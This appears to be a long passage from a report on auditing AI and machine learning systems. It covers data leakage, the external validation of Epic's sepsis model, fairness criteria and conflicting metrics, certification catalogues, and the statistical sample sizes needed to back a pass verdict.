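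The auditor asks for the code that divided the data and for the patient numbers in each set. No patient number should appear in both lists, and a computer can compare them in seconds. If the hospital has deleted the numbers to protect privacy, the auditor needs a substitute identifier that is the same across all of a patient's records. If the lists overlap, the developers should retrain the model on a split with no shared patients and report the new result. Riksrevisjonen also asks whether there is enough data to keep the sets separate.

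A single input can cause a similar problem. Epic Systems, an American supplier of patient-record software, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the possible reasons for that version's poor results in hospitals. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a warning based on the prescription comes too late to be much use. An auditor can look for such inputs by asking when each value becomes available and whether it exists only if someone already suspects the outcome.

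Auditors can also train a simpler model on the same data for comparison, which Beckstrom recommends when the developers have chosen a model that is hard to explain. If the simpler model performs equally well, the developers need a reason other than performance for their choice.

Repeating the whole training process is the most laborious check. Schwarz tried it on a published model that predicts sepsis in intensive care, using the original team's instructions and code and four datasets. The rerun produced an AUC of 0.717, which is 5.83% below the published value. When the model predicted sepsis, it was right 28.3% of the time, 11.03% below the published value. The third measure, how early the model warned of sepsis, produced no meaningful values, probably because of an error in the code. Schwarz still concluded that the results were reproducible in their order of magnitude, since the best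 models also ranked similarly.

Differences in hardware, software and code versions made the work difficult even though the code was public. A rerun also repeats any mistake in the original design, as the accountants' reperformance of old cases does. Applying Schwarz's method to the 500 X-rays with the original split would confirm the inflated result. Auditors should therefore examine the split before they spend weeks reproducing the training.

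### Deployment: performance that does not carry over

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 27,697 of their own patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model had an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* describes this as substantially worse than the developer had reported. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study.

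Part of the gap came from the labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis but wasn't wrong. Epic relied on billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not meaningful for treating patients. Testing the tool against the same codes could not have exposed the problem.

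Results also varied widely between hospitals, so a good result at one did not guarantee a good result at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of the first version.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own historical data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had all made this adjustment. To compare the systems, they set each system's alarm threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

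| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers an alarm | Visits with sepsis | Flagged visits that involved sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four sites, where the old one's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, but most alarms were still false. Out of 10,000 visits in Michigan, about 410 involve sepsis, and the model flags 246 of them. It also flags 17% of the 9,590 visits without sepsis, producing about 1,630 false alarms. MetroHealth has the highest AUC but a lower share of correct alarms than Oregon because sepsis is much rarer among its patients. The sites also use different thresholds. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught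 fewer than 60% of its cases.

These figures exclude between 9.8% and 30.1% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the researchers followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count was available yet. The AUC is therefore less informative for a hospital that mainly wants help with patients who arrive already seriously ill.

Before a hospital switches on such a model, the auditor should ask for the supplier's test report, including how it defines the outcome, and for the hospital's own test and its reasons for choosing the threshold. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly skip this local test. The auditor can have the model score real patients for a while without showing staff the scores, and then compare the scores with what happened to the patients. The four health systems did something similar by keeping the old version running in the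 background, which let the researchers compare both versions on the same patients.

Different organisations may hold the records for different stages. *AI auditing*, the European Data Protection Board's checklist, separates training an algorithm, operating it and making decisions based on it, and notes that a different organisation may be responsible for each. In the sepsis case, Epic knows how it trained the model, and the hospital knows which alarms its staff acted on.

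### Operation: drift, over-reliance and missing logs

Riksrevisjonen considers testing and maintenance riskier for AI than for traditional software because a model's performance can change over time. It looks for a documented plan that reserves staff time for monitoring the results and retraining the model. To check for drift, an auditor can compare recent inputs and error rates with those from launch. Error rates often can't be measured until much later. For example, a bank may wait two years to find out whether a borrower defaults. A change in the inputs may therefore be the only early sign of drift.

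Staff can also come to rely on a system too much. An auditor can calculate how often they depart from its recommendations, but if loan officers accept 98% of them, the recommendations may be excellent or the officers may be accepting them without reading them. Giving the officers practice cases with recommendations known to be wrong would help distinguish these explanations, much like the shuffled list that the auditors of the calibration assistant proposed. Too many false alarms can have the opposite effect, leading staff to ignore correct alerts too. Wong and colleagues recommend suppressing repeat alerts, and simulated a rule that silences them for eight hours after the first.

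Auditors can only run these checks if the organisation keeps logs. A useful log contains the time, the inputs, the model version, the output and the decision a person then took. The version is easy to forget, but without it nobody can tell whether a surprising score came from an unusual case or a recent update. Riksrevisjonen asks what the organisation logs, who reviews the logs, who has special access to the system and who must approve changes to the model. An auditor can pick twenty past decisions and ask the organisation to reconstruct each one from its logs.

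### Faults, records and checks by stage

| Stage | Typical fault | Record to request | Check to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Target is a poor substitute for the real goal | Statement of purpose, target and reasons | Compare groups with the same score on a second measure of the goal |
| Data | Groups missing from the sample | Datasheet | Compare group shares with the people affected |
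| Data | Wrong labels | Labelling instructions | Have experts relabel a random sample |
| Data | Unknown origin | Source files and legal basis | Trace sample records to their source |
| Model building | Inputs that reveal the outcome or come too late | List of inputs and when each becomes available | Remove suspect inputs and retrain |
| Testing | Same patient in training and test data | Code for the split, patient numbers | Look for overlaps, then retrain with a clean split |
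| Deployment | Performance does not carry over to a new site | Supplier's and local test reports, reasons for the threshold | Run the model silently on local cases |
| Operation | Drift | Monitoring and retraining plan | Compare recent inputs and errors with those at launch |
| Operation | Over-reliance by staff | Log of recommendations and decisions | Use practice cases with known wrong recommendations |
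| Operation | Missing logs | Logs with model versions | Reconstruct past decisions |

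## How is a principle such as fairness turned into a criterion that can be checked?

Many of the checks in the previous section involve a comparison, for example between a group's share of the training data and its share of the population. An auditor can't test a bank's promise to treat applicants fairly until someone has decided which groups to compare, what to measure and how large a difference is acceptable.

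### From a principle to a target interval

Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, published its AI Assessment Catalog in 2021 to guide developers and auditors through these decisions. The English edition, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), sorts the risks of a machine learning system into six dimensions: fairness, reliability, transparency, data protection, safety and security, and the balance between human control and the system's autonomy. The German initiative MISSION KI has since built on the catalog, according to Fraunhofer IAIS (2025).

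The work starts with a short profile of the system that covers what it does, its inputs and outputs, where people will use it and where they shouldn't. The assessor then rates the need for protection on each dimension, such as fairness, as low, medium or high, depending on the damage a failure could do. For fairness, software that predicts machine failures has a low need, and software that suggests whom to tag in a photo has a medium need. Automated lending has a high need because it controls access to an essential service.

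A low rating ends the examination of that dimension, so if the rating is wrong, all the later checks on that dimension are skipped. Poretschkin and colleagues list personalised advertising among their examples of low need, which is debatable, since an advert for a job or a flat may reach some groups and not others. They don't allow a low rating for reliability, arguing that if errors didn't matter, a random generator could do the job.

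Dimensions with a medium or high rating go on to a risk analysis. The two risk areas for fairness are unfair behaviour that the model learns during development and unfairness that arises in operation, for example because the model learns from new data or the law changes. The bank from the earlier sections would first list the groups its credit model could disadvantage, starting with those defined by the characteristics in Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, such as ethnic origin, gender, religion, disability and age. Then it would state which differences in treatment it considers justified. In the catalogue's insurance example, a premium may reasonably depend on age if age affects the expected costs, but car insurers shouldn't charge men and women different premiums.

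The bank chooses a metric and a target interval (the range of values it will accept) only at this point. It might require that the share of reliable borrowers whom the model wrongly rates as likely to default differ by at most three percentage points between age groups. It has to justify both the metric and the interval, and do the same for bias in the training data.

The catalogue contains no thresholds of its own because a number that suits one system would be too strict or too lax for another. Poretschkin and colleagues illustrate this with machine translation, where the BLEU score measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely a translation matches a human one. They cite a recommended minimum of 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters.

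Next, the bank documents what it has done in the data, the model, the surrounding software and daily operation to meet its targets. It might give loans to under-25s more weight in training, test the model on loans left out of training, and check whether any rule applied after scoring brings the disparity back.

The assessor then works back up from the criteria to an overall verdict. In each risk area, the assessor compares the results with the criteria and records every deviation, though a missed target doesn't automatically mean failure. For each dimension, the assessor rates the remaining risk as negligible, acceptable or unacceptable. The system can't be called trustworthy if the risk is unacceptable in even one dimension with a medium or high need for protection. If a risk is acceptable but not negligible, the developers have to show that they could hardly reduce it without making something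 else worse.

Credit scoring has many such conflicts between dimensions. Collecting more information about applicants usually makes predictions more accurate, but it conflicts with data minimisation and may bring in sensitive characteristics. A model that experts can interpret may predict less accurately than one they can't, and Poretschkin and colleagues think a bank could accept that loss after careful consideration. They give no formula for weighing one dimension against another, so two competent assessors could reach different verdicts from the same file.

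### Criteria for training data

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has taken a similar approach to the quality of training data. In July 2025 it published QUAIDAL, a draft catalogue mainly for providers of high-risk systems. According to Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), the catalogue translates abstract requirements into building blocks, then measures, and finally metrics and methods. It has ten quality criteria and 143 metrics and methods, as heise online's *Data quality* reports.

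One of the ten criteria is representativeness. To meet it, developers record as many relevant characteristics of the target population as possible, weight subgroups deliberately and make sure that the data cover rare combinations of these characteristics. At the bank, a simple comparison of group shares would have revealed the problem, because under-25s had received about 1% of the withheld loans but made up 20% of the borrowers whom the auditors later examined.

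Users of the Fraunhofer catalogue start from the risks of one system, while QUAIDAL starts from qualities that training data should have in general, so developers don't have to invent metrics but must choose from a long list. BSI has also published a test catalogue for AI in finance, with almost 100 criteria in ten areas, including fairness, according to d-fine's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*. A planned European standard will define further metrics for datasets, according to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*.

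Even flawless data don't guarantee a result that everyone would call fair, because people mean different things by the word.

### How the metric decides the verdict

Poretschkin and colleagues list 19 definitions of fairness that developers may choose from, and some of them conflict. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to flag applications that probably contain an error. Staff check the flagged ones by hand, which delays payment by several weeks. The office wants to know whether the model is fair to people who fill in the form in a second language. Half of their applications contain an error, compared with 20% of those from native speakers.

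Four quantities describe the model's performance for each group:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of applications that contain an error.
- The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of applications with an error that the model flags.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged applications that really contain an error.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of error-free applications that the model flags anyway.

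They are tied together by arithmetic:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The first term, *p*/(1 − *p*), is the number of applications with an error per error-free application. Multiplying it by TPR gives the number of justified flags per error-free application. The middle term, (1 − PPV)/PPV, is the number of false flags per justified flag. The product of all three terms is therefore the number of false flags per error-free application, which is the false positive rate.

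Suppose PPV and TPR are both 0.8 in both groups. For second-language applicants, the formula gives 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20. For native speakers, it gives 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05. With 1,000 applications from each group, the model's record looks like this:

| | Second language | Native speakers | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications with an error | 500 | 200 | |
| Justified flags | 400 | 160 | |
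| False flags | 100 | 40 | |
| Predictive parity: flagged applications that contain an error | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Equal opportunity: applications with an error that the model flags | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Predictive equality: error-free applications that the model flags | 20% | 5% | No |
| Overall accuracy: applications classified correctly | 80% | 92% | No |
| Statistical parity: all applications that the model flags | 50% | 20% | No |

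The model passes two of the five criteria and fails three. The office can truthfully report that a flag is equally reliable for both groups, even though applicants in one group who made no mistake are four times as likely to wait for their money as those in the other.

Better training data can't remove this conflict while the base rates differ. If PPV and TPR are equal across the groups, the false positive rates must differ, unless the model raises no false flags or catches no errors. To lower the false positive rate for second-language applicants from 20% to 5% with the same PPV, the model would have to catch only 20% of that group's applications with errors, down from 80%. If it still caught 80%, its PPV for that group would have to rise to 94%. The office would need a better model for second-language applicants, and flags would then be more reliable for them than for native speakers.

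The base rate can also be wrong. If staff used to check second-language applications more closely, they will have found a larger share of the errors in them, and part of the difference between 50% and 20% will be due to the closer checking.

The choice of metric should depend on who is harmed by errors. In this example, a false flag harms people who did nothing wrong, which is a strong reason to use the false positive rate. Predictive parity mainly reflects how much of the staff's checking is worthwhile. The Fraunhofer catalogue requires developers to document how they deal with conflicting definitions of fairness, but it doesn't rank the definitions, so an office that chose predictive parity and argued for it well could still pass. An auditor who has the counts can calculate all five measures in minutes and should report them together.

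The bank's criterion in the first section has a similar gap. It limited defaults only among borrowers the model rated as safe, so a model could meet that limit in every age group while turning away reliable applicants under 25 far more often than those over 40.

### Trying the criteria on a real system

Criteria that seem sensible may not work on a real system. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) applied the Fraunhofer catalogue to the software behind RIOT, an art installation. A webcam films the viewer's face, a model estimates the emotion, and the film on the screen changes accordingly. In an earlier attempt, described in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), the team could only list the software's faults because nobody was developing it any more. This time they rebuilt the model to repair them.

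The team examined fairness and reliability, both of which it had rated as medium. It left out other dimensions with the same rating for lack of time, so it couldn't give the overall verdict that ends a full assessment.

The rebuilt model sorts faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise. It classified 53.88% of the validation images correctly, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Without demographic labels, nobody could assess fairness. Tests then revealed a problem that the accuracy figures did not show, which was that the model gave its chosen emotion a probability of only about 27%. The entropy of its predictions, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, was 1.38. The maximum for four categories is about 1.39, so the model was assigning almost equal probabilities to all four emotions.

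The team enlarged the network from about 1,700 parameters to over 300,000 and added another collection of photographs. They altered copies of the images to imitate poor light, headscarves and caps. They labelled faces by gender, race and age using FairFace, a program that estimates these characteristics, so any mistakes FairFace made carry over into the fairness results.

| | Accuracy of the improved model |
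|---|---|
| All test images | 68.19% |
| Female / male faces | 69.78% / 66.22% |
| Caucasian / Asian / African-American faces | nearly 70% / 67% / 62% |
| People under 70 | over 68% |
| People aged 70 and over | 45.61% |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the model now met the catalogue's requirements for both dimensions. This conclusion depends on a minimum accuracy of 60% and on a judgement that the 7.85-percentage-point gap between racial groups is acceptable. They justify neither, although the catalogue requires reasons for target intervals. Accuracy for people aged 70 and over is well below 60%. The team records this as a known limitation, explaining that it found no further training data for this group and that older people aren't the installation's main audience. The catalogue permits documented deviations, but this one is inconsistent with the paper's statement that the gaps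 are acceptable in all the categories tested.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure of fairness here. It can't show whether the model mislabels calm faces as angry more often for one group than for another, which would matter a lot if a security firm used the software.

The confidence criterion is also flawed, because a stated probability is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. The team counts the rise in the model's confidence from 27% to 78.7% as a gain in reliability. If 78.7% is the average over all test images, the old model was underconfident by about 27 percentage points and the new one is overconfident by about 10. The gap is smaller, but overconfidence is usually the more dangerous error. A limit on the gap between confidence and accuracy would have been a better criterion, and the catalogue does list unrealistic estimates of uncertainty as a risk.

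The study is good evidence that a catalogue can help developers. The fairness questions led the team to look for demographic data, and much of the documentation was a by-product of the repairs. The study is much weaker evidence that the resulting verdict is sound, because the same people built the model, set the thresholds and decided that it passed. As with the etami pilots, no second team repeated the assessment.

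### Which principles already have usable criteria?

In *AI Assessment in Practice* (2024), Forster, Schilling and colleagues worked with CertX, a Swiss certification company, to derive a list of objectives from 38 standards, laws and guidance documents. Each objective has one or more "means of compliance", which can be a process, a document or a technical test. For example, one objective is that the applicant for certification should define performance metrics. To comply, the applicant chooses metrics for each task, states the expected results on the training, validation and test data, and justifies the choice.

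The scheme's 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance are spread very unevenly across areas. Human oversight has 62 objectives and safety has two. The first version had 256 means of compliance for transparency and reliability alone, and the current one has 158 for these two areas. A certifier who only counted fulfilled items would therefore get a score that depended heavily on how finely the team had divided each area.

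To connect the objectives with measurements, the team evaluated 95 technical methods. For reliability, it selected 50 methods and 35 metrics for practical trials, based partly on their running time and the computing power they required. It also built software that repeats the tests whenever someone changes the model's code or data. The team tried its methods on two image recognition systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. The paper calls these trials a demonstration of the scheme's effectiveness, but it reports no verdict on either system and no faults that the methods found. The trials show only that the tests can run on real systems.

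Forster and colleagues postponed fairness, explaining that the field has no universally accepted metrics for it. Waiting for such metrics may not help much, because the benefits office's dilemma comes from arithmetic, and further research won't produce a metric that satisfies both the staff and the applicants. A certifier could instead require several metrics and a reasoned choice between them.

Other principles lack mature test methods. To keep track of them, Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues (2022) proposed a Certification Readiness Matrix in *Towards Auditable AI Systems*. It grew out of a workshop held by BSI, the TÜV association and Fraunhofer HHI. The rows are the stages of the lifecycle and the system's organisational and physical surroundings. The columns are security, safety, performance, robustness, interpretability, traceability and risk management. Each cell gets a score from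 0 (nobody can audit it yet) to 10 (auditors can examine it fully).

The group filled in a matrix for each of the workshop's ten talks, then combined them by taking the highest score for each cell. If robustness testing scored 8 in one use case and 2 in the other nine, the combined matrix would show 8. The combined matrix therefore shows the best that auditors could do in 2021, and most systems would have scored lower. Traceability, risk management and parts of performance scored highest, because auditors can largely adapt methods they already use for other software. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability need the most work.

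Berghoff and colleagues based the scores on experience and intuition, warned readers not to overrate them, and planned to write proper rules for scoring within a year. They treated bias, data protection and human oversight as ethical questions outside the paper's scope. Even a rough matrix could help an auditor word a report, since a pass calls for more caution in a field where the methods are immature.

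### Box-ticking

Mökander's warning that audits can become a box-ticking exercise applies especially to catalogues. All twelve measures in the fairness part of the Fraunhofer catalogue call for documentation, but only four call for a test report. A developer can write a fluent justification for a lenient metric, and a hurried assessor can mark the item as complete. Autischer and colleagues found the emotion model's low confidence only by running it, and they recommend combining documentation with technical tests.

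A criterion has to be written down before anyone can contest it. If the team behind the emotion model had only declared it fair, a critic would have had nothing specific to dispute. Because the paper gives a 60% threshold and the accuracy for each age group, any reader can see that the model falls short for people aged 70 and over and ask why the threshold doesn't apply to them. Applicants to the benefits office could likewise challenge a rule that allows a gap of 15 percentage points in false positive rates.

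This defence works only if the people affected, or someone acting for them, can read the criteria and the results. If both stay in a confidential file, only the auditor can object. The timing of the threshold also matters, because developers who set it after seeing the results can always choose one that the model meets.

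## How many test cases does a pass verdict need?

An auditor needs enough test cases to decide whether a system meets a written criterion. Suppose the criterion is an error rate below 1%. A system that is wrong 2% of the time has a 13% chance of getting through a hundred test cases without an error, so a hundred may be too few.

TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, and Johannes Kepler University Linz have developed an audit method to address this problem. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) introduced its central idea, "functional trustworthiness", in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*. They argue that nobody can work out in advance how a deep neural network will behave, since it may fail on an input that lies between several it handles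 correctly. Its error rate therefore has to be measured, as in a drug trial. This takes a precisely defined application domain, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and a statistical test on cases drawn independently from the domain.

### Defining the application domain

Schweighofer and colleagues use the example of a system that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts, which one type of machine makes at several sites in Austria. The domain definition describes how the photos are taken and where the system operates. It also sets technical requirements, such as the size and colour of the parts and the resolution of the photos, so that an informed person can tell whether the system suits a new site. Finally, it explains how to draw the test cases.

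The sampling plan can change the result a lot. Suppose 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red, and the system is right about all the blue parts but only 60% of the red ones. If auditors pick parts at random from production, they will measure about 92% accuracy. If they pick equal numbers of each colour, they will measure 80%. Both figures are correct, but without the sampling plan, a customer can't interpret either of them and an outsider can't repeat the test.

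Two people may read the written definition differently, so Schweighofer and colleagues refer to how an "average informed user" would understand it, by analogy with the average consumer in product liability law. Borderline cases remain, such as whether a dark orange part counts as red. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) proposes a more formal approach: testers describe the domain with an ontology (a structured description of the things and conditions a system can meet) and add probabilities. The ontology helps them cover the whole domain and the probabilities help them get the proportions right, although someone still has to estimate the probabilities.

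### Setting the minimum and testing it

Nessler and colleagues use the risk analysis to set the highest acceptable likelihood of failure, and the model has to stay below it. In ordinary risk management, engineers instead estimate how likely a failure is and plan accordingly. For example, a factory might check 200,000 parts a year and lose €50 on each wrong verdict. If it can bear a loss of €100,000 a year, it can accept 2,000 wrong verdicts, or 1%. In practice, it would probably set separate limits for missed scratches and false alarms because they have different costs.

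The auditors then test whether the system could have reached its score by luck. In an example from Schweighofer and colleagues, the minimum accuracy is 90%. A system that gets 94 out of 100 cases right fails, while one that gets 188 out of 200 right passes, although both score 94%. A system with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least that well in 11.7% of tests with 100 cases, which is above the usual limit of 5%, but in only 3.2% of tests with 200. With 100 cases, a system would need to get 96 right to pass.

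### What changed after 2021

The first version of the catalogue, which Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) presented in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, had about 200 requirements. It covered only models that learn from labelled examples, and only uses in which a failure could do limited, temporary harm. It already required minimum performance levels and a test set that the developers had not used. For all but the least critical systems, it also required a field test with entirely new data.

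The 2021 version required the test set to be "representative". Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, who had all worked on that version, later criticised similar wording in the draft AI Act. They called such wording meaningless unless the test set is a random sample drawn after training from a well-defined distribution. The 2025 version follows this principle and has separate sections on the application domain and the quantitative test. It also adds a way to retest updated models, whereas under the 2021 version even a small update required a follow-up audit.

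Nessler and colleagues also object to rules about the make-up of training data, because only a test of the trained model shows how it behaves. They are right that measuring errors requires such a test, but explaining the errors can also require the training records, as it did at the bank.

### Mistakes the auditors found

Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes from their audits. Some developers trained and tested a system intended for all of Europe only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Others imitated difficult operating conditions with image filters, so neither the training nor the test data included photos taken in those conditions. There was also data leakage, for instance when images from one video ended up in both sets.

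Some test sets were also too small to support a confident conclusion, and some developers skipped the statistical test or based it on wrong assumptions. Others found systematic weaknesses in unusual cases but ignored them because the overall score seemed good enough. In some projects, a simple set of rules from an expert could have replaced machine learning.

The list is useful, but it doesn't include the number of audits or how often each mistake occurred. Schweighofer and colleagues also don't report a controlled comparison, such as having two teams audit the same system with different methods. Several of them work for TÜV AUSTRIA, which sells certificates based on the catalogue. The best argument for the method is therefore its mathematics, which anyone can check.

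### From an error limit to a sample size

The simplest test allows no errors at all. If a system's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it gets *n* independent cases right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditors want a system at the limit to have at most a small chance, α, of passing:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives the number of cases:

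*n* ≥ ln(α)/ln(1 − *p*)

For a limit of 1% and 95% confidence (α = 0.05), ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = −2.9957/−0.01005 = 298.07, so the auditors need 299 cases without an error. For a limit of 0.1%, they need 2,995. A good rule of thumb is three divided by the limit.

"95% confidence" means a system at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean a passing system is 95% certain to be good enough, because that also depends on how many bad systems developers submit.

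A test that allows no errors needs few cases but fails many good systems. Auditors can allow some errors if they test more cases. The table shows what happens with a limit of 1% and 95% confidence:

| Test cases | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% | over 99% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 79% | over 99% |
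| 3,000 | 20 | 92% | over 99% |

With 1,000 cases, the auditors can't allow a fifth error, because a system at the limit would then pass 6.6% of the time. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the allowed rate, makes five errors on average and fails 56% of the time. Its developers would be wise to pay for a larger test. A larger sample can reduce both wrong passes and wrong failures. Schweighofer and colleagues write that auditors can't control both at the same time, but that is true only when the number of cases is fixed.

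Verifying a limit of one error in a million takes about three million correctly labelled cases. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, consider testing on that scale infeasible and suggest covering critical inputs with a limited test set. This finds faults with fewer cases, but it doesn't show how often they will occur in use unless the testers know how common each kind of input is. Nessler and colleagues accept drawing more cases from critical regions if the developers adjust the calculation and justify it mathematically. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider testing alone insufficient for systems that pose significant risks.

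### Each subgroup needs its own sample

Suppose the factory also paints 2% of its parts green. A random sample of 299 parts will contain about six green ones. Even if the system is right about all six, its error rate for green parts could be as high as 39%. To show that this rate is below 1%, the auditors need 299 green parts. They would have to pick about 15,000 parts at random to find that many, so it is better to select green parts directly. To show the same for each of five colours, they need 1,495 parts.

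If the system has to pass for every colour, adding colours doesn't make a wrong pass more likely, because a system that is too unreliable on red parts still has at most a 5% chance of passing the red test. But adding colours makes a good system more likely to fail. One with a true error rate of 0.1% for every colour has a 74% chance of passing each test and only a 22% chance of passing all five.

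If the auditors instead make a separate statement about each colour, with a 5% risk per test, the chance that at least one statement is wrong can reach 23%. Schweighofer and colleagues describe one solution, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each colour then needs 459 parts without an error instead of 299. They want to limit the overall risk of error in this way across the whole set of minimum requirements, which is stricter than necessary if a single failure already blocks the certificate.

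### Testing again until the system passes

A developer whose system fails will usually want to try again. Suppose the true error rate is exactly 1%, the auditors draw a fresh sample each time, and each test has a 5% chance of a wrong pass. The chance of passing at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. In ten attempts, it is 40%. The same thing happens if a developer submits ten versions of a system, none better than the first, and publishes only the successful report.

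The simplest remedy is to fix the number of attempts in advance and divide the 5% equally among them. With three attempts, each test needs 408 cases without an error.

For models that developers keep updating, Schweighofer and colleagues propose two other procedures. In fixed sequence testing, auditors test every version at the full 5%, but after the first failure no later version can pass. This is harsh, since a system with a true error rate of 0.5% has a 56% chance of failing its first test with 1,000 cases. In the fallback procedure, auditors divide the 5% between the versions beforehand, for example into 2%, 2% and 1%. If the first version passes, its 2% carries over and the second is tested at 4%, but if the first fails, the second is tested at only 2%. Either procedure works only if someone counts every attempt, including those with rival certifiers.

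### When the assumptions fail

These calculations assume independent draws, correct labels and a fixed domain.

Suppose the auditors have 300 photos of only 30 parts, ten of each. If the system is always either right or wrong about all ten photos of a part, the 300 photos contain no more information than 30 would. A test without errors then rules out only error rates above about 9.5%, instead of the 1% for 300 independent photos. In less extreme cases, the effective sample size is roughly *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the total number of photos, *m* is the number per part and ρ is the correlation between results for the same part. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 55.

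Test cases must also be independent of the system's development. Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification because some information about them will eventually reach the developers. After a failed test, for example, the developers could correct the errors they were shown without otherwise improving the system.

Wrong labels can distort the result in either direction. If the factory's inspectors mislabel 1% of the parts at random, a perfect system will appear to make about ten errors in 1,000 cases, and will fail 97% of the time. But if the system learned from the same inspectors, it may share their mistakes. Suppose it misjudges 2% of the parts, and the inspectors make the same mistake on three quarters of these. Its apparent error rate is then 0.5%, which gives it a 44% chance of passing a test it should fail. The bank has no labels for applicants it turns away, and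 could get them only by granting some loans it would normally refuse.

The domain may also change after the test. If the factory starts painting half of its parts red, the accuracy of the scratch detector in the earlier example will fall from 92% to 80%, even though nothing else about the parts or the model has changed. Schweighofer and colleagues give an upper limit on how much the error rate can rise, which is the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. If 5% of the photos now come from an unfamiliar camera, the distance is at most 0.05, so an error rate of 0.5% could rise to about 5.5%. The limit holds only if the correct answer for each photo stays the same. If a customer starts rejecting shallower scratches, the photos look the same but the old labels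 are wrong, and monitoring the inputs won't reveal the problem.

### General-purpose models

The scratch detector works with a particular machine, camera and set of parts. But people use a general-purpose language model for recipes, contracts and program code, and keep finding new uses, so there is no stable population of requests to sample.

Nessler and colleagues thought that auditors could still test an assistant on typical first prompts. But users who don't like the first answer rephrase the question until they get what they want. Auditors can't predict from a random sample of prompts what this deliberate search will find. Schweighofer and colleagues leave the assessment of models without a specific intended use to future work.

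Developers usually report how such models perform on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test questions. Recent statistical work makes these scores easier to interpret. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses explicit statistical models to estimate how difficult each question is and where the variation in results comes from. ExecutiveGov reports that it distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions from accuracy on a wider population of similar questions.

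Even the ranking of two models can be uncertain. If each gets about 80% of 2,000 questions right, the margin of error for the difference is about 2.5 percentage points when the results are treated as separate samples. A two-point lead could therefore be chance, though comparing the models question by question can narrow the margin. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

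Many evaluators now have an AI model mark the answers, so the marks may be wrong and may not be independent of each other. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) models how a judge's marks depend on those it gave earlier in the same batch, and studies whether shuffling the answers and averaging the marks helps. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) offers software that can correct AI marks using a smaller number of human labels. In its simulations, controlling false positives without making the test worse at detecting real differences was hardest with samples of about 15.

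NIST has also started an evaluation programme with test data that developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This keeps the questions out of the training data, but researchers and other experts chose which questions to contribute, so they aren't a random sample of what users ask. A model with a good average score can still behave unreliably. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to NIST based on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models, treats accuracy as necessary but not sufficient. Its preliminary results are consistent with field reports that AI agents do worse in real use than on benchmarks.

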